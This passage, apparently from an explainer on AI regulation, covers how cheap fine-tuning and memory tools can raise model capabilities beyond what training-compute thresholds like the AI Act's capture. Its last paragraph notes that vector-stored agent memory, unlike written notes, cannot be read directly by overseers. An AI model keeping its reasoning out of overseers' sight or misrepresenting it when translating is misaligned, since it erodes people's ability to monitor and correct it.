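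Many more people can afford such improvements than can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues find that fine-tuning for these techniques typically costs less than 1% of the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so fine-tuning a similar model would typically cost under $500,000. They suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. The AI Act can also cover models below its threshold, because the European Commission can designate them on other grounds, including their capabilities.

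Training compute is still of some use as a guide. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra training usually improves a model across many tasks, while these techniques often help with only a few. For instance, Sandlund's small model came close to GPT-5.4 on long OOLONG documents, but that doesn't make it as capable overall. If stronger models gain more from the same memory tools, as GPT-4 did from MemGPT's, training compute may rank models in roughly the right order while understating what all of them can do.

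The kind of memory also affects oversight, because people can read an agent's written notes but can't directly read memory stored as vectors. To interpret the vectors, they would have to rely on the model's own translation or on limited tools.
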